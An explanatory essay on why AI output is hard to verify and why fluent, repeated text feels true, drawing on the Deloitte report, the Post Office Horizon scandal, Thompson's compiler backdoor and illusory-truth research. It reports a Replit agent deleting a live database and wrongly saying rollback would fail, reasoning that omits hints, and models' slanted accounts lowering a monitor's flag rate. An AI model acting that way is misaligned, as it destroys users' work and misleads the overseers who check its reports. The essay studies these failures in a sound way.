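Models often drop qualifications. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. A typical error turned a result about the patients in one study into a claim about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Developers have since replaced these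 models, but among those tested, the newer models tended to do worse than the older ones.

A citation can point a user to evidence the model did not write, but the user still has to find out whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is correct. The link-checking tool described earlier helps only with checking that the source exists.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the sources LLMs cite support their medical statements. When GPT-4o could search the web, about 30 percent of its individual statements had no support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers to questions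 about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent.

An invented source is easier to expose than a real one that does not support the claim, because searching a library catalogue may be enough, though someone still has to do it.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report on the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The department had commissioned the report from the consulting firm Deloitte for 440,000 Australian dollars. Newsday (2025) reported that it cited academic papers that do not exist and quoted words that do not appear in the federal court judgment it named. The judgment is real, and Region, an Australian news site, identifies it as *Amato v the Commonwealth*, from 2019.

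Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. According to Graell (2025), he was reading the report in early August when he noticed book titles he did not recognise. Some of the supposed authors worked near him, so he knocked on their doors and asked whether they had written the books. One title, attributed to a professor of constitutional law, was on a subject outside her field. Rudge then told the press, and Accounting Times credits Paul Karp of the *Australian Financial Review* with the first story.

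The footnotes appeared to offer an independent check on the report, and in a sense they did, because anyone could have looked up the titles. Most readers of a report on welfare software would have had no reason to. Rudge knew the field well enough to expect certain books and be surprised by others. He could also ask the people named as authors, who would know whether they had written the books.

Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that a deputy secretary asked Deloitte for "a response and assurance" about the allegations by the end of the day. It was reasonable to ask the firm for an explanation, but its assurance could not have shown that the books existed.

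Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. The corrected version, published in October, removed more than a dozen of the errors and disclosed the use of a tool based on GPT-4o. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Rudge pointed out that some of the invented references had each been replaced by several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims were not based on any particular source. The new references show that literature on the subject exists, but if he is right, someone may have chosen them to fit claims that were already written.

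### Web pages that repeat AI text

A user who distrusts an AI answer may search the web for confirmation and find three pages that agree. Those pages may not be independent evidence, because one model may have written all three, or their authors may have copied from one another.

In 2023, a Google search for an African country beginning with K could return a highlighted answer that there was none, although Kenya came closest because it "starts with a 'K' sound". Google had taken the text from a web page that reproduced an answer from ChatGPT. Anyone who got the same answer from ChatGPT and checked it on Google would have found it confirmed. This error was easy to catch because most people know how to spell Kenya, but a wrong notice period or drug dose would have been much harder to spot.

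A web search can still expose an error that arose in only one conversation, since nobody else is likely to have published it. Searching is a poor test for errors that models make often, because those are the most likely to have reached the web. It works better when the user can trace a claim to a source that predates the models or rests on an observation, such as a court's own copy of a judgment.

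In 2025, Originality.ai, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, examined the sources that Google's AI Overviews cited for about 29,000 queries on subjects such as health, money and law. It classified roughly one in ten as AI-written. Because detectors misclassify some pages, this is only a rough estimate of how often a citation may not be independent. It does not measure how often the cited pages are wrong, since an AI-written page may be accurate.

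### Tests from the model that wrote the code

Suppose the user now asks the assistant for a program that works out the last day to give notice on a contract ending on 31 December. The notice period is 90 days, so the correct answer is 2 October. The assistant mistakenly uses 30 days, so its program returns 1 December. It also writes a test that expects 1 December, so the user sees the test pass.

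The test is still useful because it would fail if the program crashed or mishandled the length of a month, and it would catch a later change that broke the calculation. But it would not catch the mistaken belief about the notice period.

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2025) examined how faulty code affects the tests a model writes from it. Across eleven models, tests written from faulty versions of real-world programs were 47 percent worse at detecting bugs than tests written from correct versions. If a program wrongly returns 1 December, a model may take that date as the intended result and write it into the test. The models wrote better tests when they were also given a plain-language description of what the code should do, because the description provided a standard that did not come from the code.

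This helps explain why clean results from the terminal agents described earlier deserved little trust. A user can improve on these tests by working out one or two expected answers from the contract before seeing the program, since a single correct date would have exposed the error.

### Logs and explanations

When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually reports what it did. The user may see a list of commands, a statement that all tests passed and an explanation of the agent's decisions. These can come from very different sources. The agent may have written the list of commands itself, in which case the list needs checking like the agent's other output. If the operating system instead recorded each command as it ran, the agent cannot change the record merely by writing something false.

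In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit when the agent deleted his live database. It told him that rolling back to an earlier version would not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The agent's admission of the deletion was useful evidence of the damage, but only trying the rollback could show that the agent was wrong about the remedy.

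A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also omit something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. A reader could still have found a bad inference or a wrong fact in the reasoning, but in most cases would not have learned why the model chose its answer.

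A system's incomplete or slanted account of its actions can mislead a reviewer who would otherwise have noticed a problem. In 2026 Anthropic found that an AI reviewer flagged far fewer of one model's problem actions when it could read the model's account of them. People can make the same mistake, and Anthropic acknowledged that its first report on the incidents had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

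### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Programmers who distrust a program's logs and test results can read its source code. Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading the source code may not be enough.

A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden alterations. The first added a secret way in whenever the compiler translated the program that checks users' passwords. The second added both alterations to the new compiler whenever the compiler translated its own source code. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the source. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, but using the altered compiler to rebuild the compiler from its clean source would produce another altered compiler.

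The source code was accurate, but readers used it to check the running program, and the link between the two depended on the suspect compiler. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves.

David A. Wheeler offered a way out in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler with a different origin. Call the suspect compiler *A*, its source code *s* and the unrelated compiler *T*, and write *A*(*s*) for the program that *A* produces from *s*. The method has three steps:

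1. Use *T* to translate the suspect compiler's source, which gives a new compiler *X* = *T*(*s*).
2. Use *X* to translate the same source again, which gives *X*(*s*).
3. Compare *X*(*s*) with *A*(*s*), bit by bit.

Two compilers usually translate the same text into different machine code, even when both are faithful, so comparing *X* with *A* would not work. But if *T* and *A* both translate faithfully, then *X* and *A* are both faithful translations of *s* and should produce identical output from the same input, provided nothing in the process varies from run to run. If *A* contains Thompson's alterations, it will copy them into *A*(*s*), while *X*(*s*) will lack them. Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it exposed one that contained a deliberate alteration.

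*T* can have bugs and even hidden alterations, as long as they do not affect the translation of *s* in the same way as the other compiler's do. This is a weaker requirement than the one Knight and Leveson's programs had to meet, where inputs that were hard for one team were often hard for others. Thompson's alteration has to recognise a particular compiler, and an unrelated program is very unlikely to do that by accident, so an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers.

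A match in Wheeler's comparison shows only that the running compiler corresponds to its source. If the source contains a mistake, both routes will reproduce it. People still have to read the source to find such mistakes, but after a match they know that it describes the compiler they are running.

### The Post Office Horizon case

In 1999, Britain's Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that later became part of Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches and entered each sale and payment into Horizon, which calculated how much cash and stock they should have. At the end of each accounting period, they counted what was there. If the count fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office expected them to make up the difference. It prosecuted many who could not or who had signed off accounts they knew did not balance.

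Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors. Some went to prison, and many lost their homes or savings.

In this case, unlike that of a summary that matches its own quotation, the check found a mismatch between Horizon's figures and the sub-postmasters' cash counts, which were independent of Horizon. But a mismatch shows only that at least one of the two figures is wrong. The Post Office assumed that Horizon's figure was correct and judged the cash against it, so it treated each error in Horizon as evidence against the person who had counted the money.

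Suppose, as a made-up example, that dishonesty causes a shortfall in 20 of 10,000 branches each year, and that software errors create a false shortfall in another 20. A shortfall is then equally likely to come from either cause. A court that assumes the software is working will blame the sub-postmaster in all 40 cases, including the 20 caused by software errors, and more printouts from Horizon will not help it tell the two kinds of case apart.

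Sub-postmasters had little evidence to challenge the figure. They could print reports of their own transactions, but they could not see the software or Fujitsu's records of its known faults. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. The Solicitors Journal notes that most sub-postmasters lacked the computing and accounting skills to locate a fault. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, reported a shortfall of about £2,000 to the helpline, and it doubled as she followed the instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting.

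In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the best evidence, so the burden fell on the person with the least access to it. In a debate republished as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, one peer told the House of Lords that the Post Office had disclosed no error logs for the 18 years before 2019.

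### How the errors came to light

The Post Office told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having such problems. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters who had them, and more came forward. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales after refusing to accept Horizon's figures, helped organise them into a campaign group. Their accounts were evidence that Horizon could not supply. People in different towns who had never met described similar unexplained losses, and a fault in the shared software would account for all of them.

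Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight, who reported in 2013 that Horizon had contained faults affecting branch accounts. A former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, then said publicly that staff could alter those accounts remotely. Bates and 554 others took the Post Office to the High Court. During the case, their lawyers finally obtained thousands of Fujitsu's internal records of faults and repairs. In December 2019 the judge found that errors in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

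Some of the decisive evidence therefore also came from the system's producer. It was better evidence than Horizon's balances because engineers had written it to record faults so that they could fix them. A fault could corrupt a branch's accounts without erasing an engineer's note about it.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned most of the rest at once. The dispute over an earlier Post Office program, Capture, was still going on in March 2026, when Lord Beamish told the Lords that the first Capture conviction was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing the appeal (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

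### The presumption that computers work

For part of Horizon's history, the law was stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the section served "no useful purpose", and its repeal took effect in 2000, the Law Gazette reports. The Post Office was among the organisations that had asked for repeal without replacement, in a letter of July 1995.

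Keeping section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters. Courts had allowed a witness who was familiar with a computer, but not an expert, to testify that it was working. The Post Office could therefore have met the requirement with a statement from its own staff or from Fujitsu, which would have been another assurance from the side whose system was in question.

Some lawyers blame the failure to disclose documents more than the presumption that computers work correctly. On their view, defendants could have rebutted the presumption if prosecutors had handed over the fault records. The objection is that defendants first have to know what to ask for. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing note from Bentham's Gaze, explains that courts treat a computer as working perfectly unless someone can show otherwise, which is hard for people who cannot examine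 it. The Ministry of Justice, however, has warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow trials, because criminal cases now routinely involve phones, cameras and breath-testing machines, and most of what these record is undisputed.

The government sought evidence on the question from January to April 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption. Courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Breath tests and phone records could usually have been admitted without argument, while figures like Horizon's would have needed support for their reliability once a defendant disputed them.

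Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that the minister, Baroness Levitt, seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. He quoted a letter in which she wrote that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts rely on their output. Baroness Kidron asked how, under any new process, a person accused because of a software fault could make their case without proper access to the system. Baroness Chakrabarti then withdrew the amendment, trusting the minister to continue the work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

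The bill has since become law without the amendment. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for 12 June record no discussion of computer evidence, and the presumption appears to remain in force in late 2026.

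## Why familiar and fluent outputs feel true

A sub-postmaster who doubted Horizon could at least count the cash, but someone who reads that a notice period is 30 days, and does not have the contract to hand, can only judge whether the figure sounds right. Psychologists have studied such judgements for almost fifty years and have found that a statement sounds more plausible to people who have seen or heard it before, even if it is false.

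### The first experiment and the size of the effect

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked college students to rate their confidence that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements were plausible but obscure, on topics ranging from politics to sports and the arts. One was that basketball became an Olympic sport in 1925. The students attended three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the other forty were new each time. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the others stayed level. Repetition raised the ratings of false statements as well as true ones.

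Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a random rating of a new one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if repetition had no effect.

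That is a small effect, but it grows with repetition. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions. Ye and colleagues found no sign of a weaker effect in the few studies that repeated a statement's meaning in different words. They did find a weaker effect for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41), and some studies of wildly implausible claims found no reliable effect. A notice period of 30 days is much closer to the statements in the 1977 experiment, since it is plausible and most readers don't know whether it is right.

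### When people know the answer

Knowing the right answer does not always prevent the effect. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed that some people who could correctly name the short pleated skirt that Scots wear still found the claim that it is called a sari more believable if they had read it before.

Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people reach such judgements. In both, *K* is the probability that a person retrieves the right answer from memory, and *F* is the probability that the person goes by how easy the statement is to process and says "true". If neither happens, the person guesses "true" with probability *G*. The models differ in which comes first. If people consult their knowledge first, the probability that they accept a false statement is

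(1 − *K*) × *F* + (1 − *K*) × (1 − *F*) × *G*.

If they go by ease first, and consult their knowledge only when ease has not already settled the matter, it is

*F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*.

Suppose a person retrieves the answer 80 percent of the time and guesses "true" half the time, and repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.3.

| Model | False statements accepted when new | False statements accepted when repeated | True statements accepted when new | True statements accepted when repeated |
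|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | 11% | 13% | 91% | 93% |
| Ease first | 19% | 37% | 91% | 93% |

Repetition barely affects people who know a subject well if they consult their knowledge before relying on how easy a statement is to process. If they rely on ease first, repetition lowers the share of false statements they catch from 81 to 63 percent, even though they know just as much. Their feeling that a statement is true also becomes weaker evidence, multiplying the odds that it is true by 4.8 when the statement is new but by only 2.5 once it is familiar.

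Fazio and colleagues' results fitted the ease-first model. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, tested both models again in three experiments that varied the share of true statements. They also found that repetition made people worse at telling true statements from false ones, as the ease-first model predicts. But they could not reject the knowledge-first model if people's knowledge of true statements differs from their knowledge of false ones. They caution that *F* may capture recognition or coherence as well as ease.

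Firm convictions do not reliably stop people from finding a claim more believable when it is repeated. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports this effect in people whose own views contradicted the claims.

### What warnings and accuracy prompts do

Warning people that some of the statements may be false does not seem to help much. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies with and without such a warning, whether it came before people first saw the statements or just before they rated them. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) note that people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their own judgements, which may be one reason warnings do not help much.

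The illusory-truth effect is much smaller when people are asked to judge the truth of each statement the first time they see it. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.10 in studies that did this, with a margin of error that includes zero. It was 0.42 when people's first task was unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each statement was, and 0.47 when they only read or listened. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* likewise reports that the effect disappeared when people focused on accuracy, whether they had seen little advertising or a lot.

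Some experiments suggest that the protection wears off after about two days. It also removes only the extra credibility that comes from repetition. A reader who stops to ask whether 30 days is right may avoid being swayed by having seen the figure twice, but still does not know what the contract says.

In studies that gave people information at first exposure indicating that a statement was false, repeated statements on average later seemed slightly less true than new ones. Corrective feedback and information about unreliable sources worked better than labels, though Ye and colleagues had only a handful of results for each. Someone must find the error before anyone can give this feedback.

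### Ease as a sign of truth

The usual explanation is that people mistake the ease of rereading a sentence for a sign that it is true. Someone who has read a sentence once can process it more quickly the next time, and psychologists call this ease processing fluency. People notice the ease more readily than they notice that it comes from the earlier reading.

In ordinary life, it is often reasonable to infer that a familiar claim is true. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of repeated opinions, explains why using football's first World Cup trophy. The trophy had one correct name, the Jules Rimet Trophy, but people could invent any number of wrong ones. A person is therefore likely to see or hear the correct name more often than any particular wrong one.

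Some made-up numbers show how strong this cue can be, and when it fails. Suppose 60 percent of the people who name the trophy get it right, and the rest divide equally among four wrong names. The word of one speaker is then right 60 percent of the time. If two speakers learned the name separately and agree, the probability that they are right is

0.6² / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 90 percent.

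If the second speaker is only repeating the first, the chance that the name is right is still 60 percent. Yet the name is just as easy to process on the second hearing whether the second speaker is repeating it or learned it independently. This ease reflects how often a person has met a claim, but its value as evidence depends on how many independent sources the claim came from. An assistant that puts "30 days" in a summary, an email and a table of key dates has shown its user one reading of the contract three times.

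People can learn to associate ease with falsehood. In an experiment that Ye and colleagues cite, repetition made statements seem less true to participants who had learned this association. Distrust of a source can also prevent repetition from increasing belief. *Repetition Does Not Increase Belief in Claims From Distrusted Politicians* reports this result for 2,484 American partisans who read real claims by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. This protection does not extend to an assistant that readers have come to trust.

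### A rival account based on memory

Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed the referential theory, in which people judge whether a statement is true by what it connects to in memory. The sentence about the trophy brings to mind a trophy, a tournament and a name. Repetition strengthens the links between these ideas, so the statement later seems to fit with other things the person knows. On this view, coherence makes a statement feel true, and ease of reading may be only one effect of coherence.

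The theories make different predictions about statements that are easy to read for some unrelated reason. If belief depends on ease, printing a new statement in a clearer colour should make it more believable, but if belief depends on links in memory, the colour should make no difference. Schmidt and Heck report that experiments of this kind have had mixed results, whereas the effect of repetition is very robust.

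A statement can also connect familiar ideas in a new way. If a person reads that one company bought another, and later reads that the second bought the first, the names are familiar but the claim has changed. Ye and colleagues describe work by Udry and Barber suggesting that repetition makes a statement seem truer only when the meaning stays consistent. This fits the referential theory better than a theory based on familiar words, though a defender of fluency can reply that ideas also become easier to process when they are repeated in the same arrangement.

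Both theories require people to have encountered the statement. A third possibility is that people reason that something they have heard before is probably true. Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach tested this by telling people that certain statements had been repeated when they had not. In two experiments with 468 people, repeating a statement had a larger effect on how true people judged it than telling them it had been repeated, so conscious reasoning about repetition cannot explain the whole effect.

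The two theories are compatible, since a coherent set of memories would also make a statement easier to process. In both, a claim can gain credibility when someone rewords it. This matters for AI text because language models can reword a claim any number of times.

### Familiar statements, familiar styles and familiar sources

An AI answer can feel familiar because the reader has seen the claim before, has seen the style before, or has found the source to be right in the past. All three can make the answer seem trustworthy, but they are not equally good evidence that it is.

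A reader who has seen a claim before has more reason to believe it only if the earlier encounter was independent of this one. Familiarity also gives the reader little information about the source. For example, a reader who recognises "30 days" from yesterday's summary of a contract has learned nothing about how well the assistant reads contracts.

An output can feel familiar because of its style, even when its claim is new. Someone who has read hundreds of an assistant's summaries knows where the key dates will appear and how the sentences will run, so they find a new summary easy to read before they have considered its contents. The layout and tone can be the same whether the summary gives the right notice period or the wrong one. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which discusses AI health information, points out that a conversational answer can mix strong evidence, weak evidence and the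 model's own additions in a single paragraph without showing the reader which is which.

A record of correct answers is evidence about a source only if someone checked the answers. Suppose a user has checked 50 notice periods reported by an assistant against the contracts and found them all correct. An assistant that gets 6 percent of such contracts wrong would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time, so this assistant's error rate on similar contracts is probably below 6 percent. But if all 50 contracts were standard office leases, the record is much weaker evidence that the assistant will correctly read a franchise agreement whose notice period depends on the date of the last renewal. If the user never opened the contracts, having had no trouble with 50 summaries is like Roxanne's ten days with her fuel gauge.

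People let the familiarity of a claim affect their trust in its source. Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach (2026), in *Repeating statements increases source credibility*, attributed 40 statements to 40 individuals and repeated half of them. Participants found the people behind the repeated statements more credible. In a second experiment, this extra credibility carried over to new statements by the same people. A third experiment, in which participants did not first rate the statements for truth, failed to reproduce the effect, but a larger one with 435 people found it whether or not participants had rated them first. Participants therefore trusted these sources more, although nobody had checked whether they were accurate. If this happens with AI assistants too, users could come to trust an assistant more because it repeats itself.

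### Experiments on AI text

The most direct evidence on style concerns length and confident wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions along with the explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o gave for their answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read the models' normal explanations.

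In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models explain their answers at three lengths and with three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy, and confident wording affected them too. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions alone, so they had little to judge by except the explanation. When the wording matched each model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording is thus misleading unless it varies with accuracy.

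*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* reports two experiments in which 1,222 people read or heard the same information from what appeared to be a chatbot, a voice assistant or an online encyclopedia. Half of the topics contained factual errors or contradictions. People judged the information more credible when it was presented conversationally.

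A newer experiment suggests that a conversational format may mainly make false information seem more credible. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), 405 people in Poland rated the credibility of two true and two false health texts from 1 to 5. Each person saw all four texts in one format, as either online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts.

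| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 |

Format made no significant difference to how credible the true texts seemed. The false texts, which promoted drinking urine as therapy and denied that most people with high blood pressure need medication, seemed more credible as a ChatGPT conversation than as an article. The difference in credibility between true and false texts shrank from one point as an article to about half a point as a conversation. Frequent users of language models were no less susceptible to this effect.

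Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that fluent language may be part of the reason. Their experiment cannot show this, because they kept the length and structure of the texts as similar as possible across formats. The forum posts, which nobody would have taken for AI writing, gained even more credibility than the chatbot. The formats also differed in other ways. For example, the article included a photograph, and a username in the forum suggested medical expertise. The experiment used only four texts, so some of the result may depend on their particular claims.

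Studies that vary how easy the prose is to read have found weaker results. In one study in *From complexity to clarity*, people compared summaries of scientific papers from the journal *PNAS* with simpler versions written by GPT. They found the GPT versions much clearer and felt they understood more, but rated them as less intelligent, only marginally more credible, and not significantly more trustworthy. Clear writing therefore does not necessarily make readers more likely to believe it, perhaps because they expect serious science to be difficult.

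### Repeated exposure to AI claims

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, came closest to testing whether repeated AI text raises belief. They collected posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19, and had ChatGPT reword them. The rewordings had a 44 percent more varied vocabulary but kept most of the meaning. They then showed each of 1,200 people a set of near-identical human posts, AI rewordings or unrelated posts.

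The AI rewordings did not significantly raise belief in the campaigns' claims. Belief in the exact claim people had read rose by 0.13 points on a six-point scale, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.29. An exploratory analysis found a larger increase among Republicans than among Democrats. Most participants already disbelieved the claims, and Dash and colleagues note that repetition works best on claims people are unsure about. The result therefore may not apply to details a reader is unsure about, such as a notice period or a drug dose.

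Compared with participants who read unrelated posts, those who read the reworded posts thought the campaigns' general message had wider support. Near-identical posts had no significant effect on perceived support, but the difference between the reworded and near-identical posts was not significant either. A reader may take ten differently worded posts for ten people's opinions even when one model generated them all from one message.

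Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, found that people judged both genuine and AI-generated images as more credible if they had seen them before.

There is little direct evidence about everyday use of AI assistants. Most experiments on style show people an answer only once, and most experiments on repetition use short statements that no assistant wrote. No study seems to have shown people the same wrong claim in an assistant's answers over several weeks, then asked them to judge it alongside claims they had not seen. Repetition raises belief in many other kinds of material, so it is reasonable to expect an effect here too, but its size is unknown.

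Asking a model to judge the claim instead does not reliably avoid the problem. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) gave four models a simulated social media feed in which one claim appeared five times. Gemma-3-4b rated repeated claims as truer, much as people do, but GPT-5-nano did not.

### When polish costs nothing

Readers also have a sensible reason to trust a well-written text. When people do all their own writing, polish takes time, and someone who has taken care with the sentences has often taken care with the facts. Polish is therefore a useful cue, but only while careful authors produce it more often than careless ones.

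Suppose a company receives 1,000 contract summaries, half from careful authors and half from careless ones. Careful authors get the notice period wrong 5 percent of the time and careless authors 30 percent, for a total of 175 errors. Careful authors polish 80 percent of their summaries, and careless authors 20 percent.

Careful authors then wrote 400 of the 500 polished summaries, and careless authors wrote the other 100. These summaries contain 20 + 30 = 50 errors, an error rate of 10 percent. The 500 rough summaries contain the other 125 errors, a rate of 25 percent. A manager who has time to compare only half the summaries with the contracts should choose the rough ones, and will catch 125 of the 175 errors, or 71 percent.

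Now suppose every author runs the finished summary through a language model that improves the prose without changing the facts. All 1,000 summaries are polished, and they still contain 175 errors. The error rate among polished summaries has risen from 10 to 17.5 percent, although no author has become less careful. Because no rough summaries remain, the manager who still checks only those catches no errors.

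The cue loses most of its value even if some authors do not use the model. If all the careful authors and 90 percent of the careless ones use it to polish their summaries, only 50 rough summaries remain. Thirty percent of these contain errors, so a rough summary is still a good reason to look at the contract. But they account for only 15 of the 175 errors, and a manager who checks only the rough summaries will miss the other 160.

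If an assistant writes the summaries, its prose may be equally smooth whether it has read the notice clause or the payment clause. Polish then has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the "yes" of an assistant that always says it is sure. A manager who learned from years of reading human writing that polished work is usually sound may still find it reassuring and not check the contracts.

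## When a tool drops out of the user's attention

A skilled carpenter driving a nail attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer, unless its head comes loose. Martin Heidegger made this example famous in *Being and Time* (1927), where he described three ways people encounter things. A tool in smooth use is ready-to-hand. When it breaks, it becomes unready-to-hand, and the user has to think about it as faulty equipment. Someone who weighs the hammer encounters it as present-at-hand, an object with its own properties.

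Philosophers call a tool transparent when its user attends to the task rather than the tool. In discussions of AI, though, "transparent" more often means that people can understand how a system works. A driver can follow a navigation app without noticing it and still have no idea how it chooses the route.

People can safely ignore a tool as long as its failures interrupt them. A hammer's failures usually do, because anyone can see a bent nail. But a summary that gives the wrong notice period reads as smoothly as a correct one, so the user keeps planning, unaware of the error.

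Smooth use is therefore evidence of a working tool only if the user would have noticed its failures. Suppose an assistant gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. A user who notices 90 of the errors is left with 910 answers that seem fine, of which about 1 percent are wrong. A user who notices only 10 has a smoother experience but is left with 990 answers that seem fine, of which about 9 percent are wrong.

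### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that a tool can become part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga makes the same trip from memory. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so on this view Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

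Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the notebook a clear case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it has something relevant in it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook.

Automatic endorsement conflicts with checking, because to check the address Otto would have to treat it as possibly wrong and compare it with something else, such as a map. Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who wrote "51st Street" by mistake. They conclude that he believes the museum is on 51st Street. He walks there as confidently as Otto walks to 53rd, and has no reason to suspect the entry until he finds no museum.

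The fourth feature, past endorsement, at least gives the user an earlier chance to check, because Otto had to accept the address before writing it down. A user who reads an assistant's answer about a contract has usually never considered that answer before. Clark and Chalmers thought it debatable whether past endorsement was necessary and put more weight on the other three features. If it isn't necessary, an answer that nobody has examined can become one of the user's beliefs. They asked whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, but did not settle the question.

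In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fall short on several counts as part of a person's mind, except perhaps for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Clark now thinks that people will routinely extend their minds with personalised AI, according to an interview quoted by Downes. New Scientist reports that he considers this neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that a power cut or cyberattack could leave people without services they depend on. A service that is always available but sometimes wrong poses a different danger, because its users may have stopped questioning it.

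A tool may not need to be trusted automatically to count as part of a person's mind. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes Dotto, who never trusts the names he recalls when he sees people's faces, although they are always correct. If these recollections are still part of Dotto's mind, people could rely on a tool just as closely while continuing to question it. The practical problem also doesn't depend on where the mind ends, since Twin Otto goes to the wrong street whether or not his notebook is part of his mind.

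### The case for tools that people notice

Interface designers often treat invisibility as a sign of quality. Michael Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, argues that this is the wrong aim for some AI tools. (He is not the David Wheeler who devised the test for compilers.)

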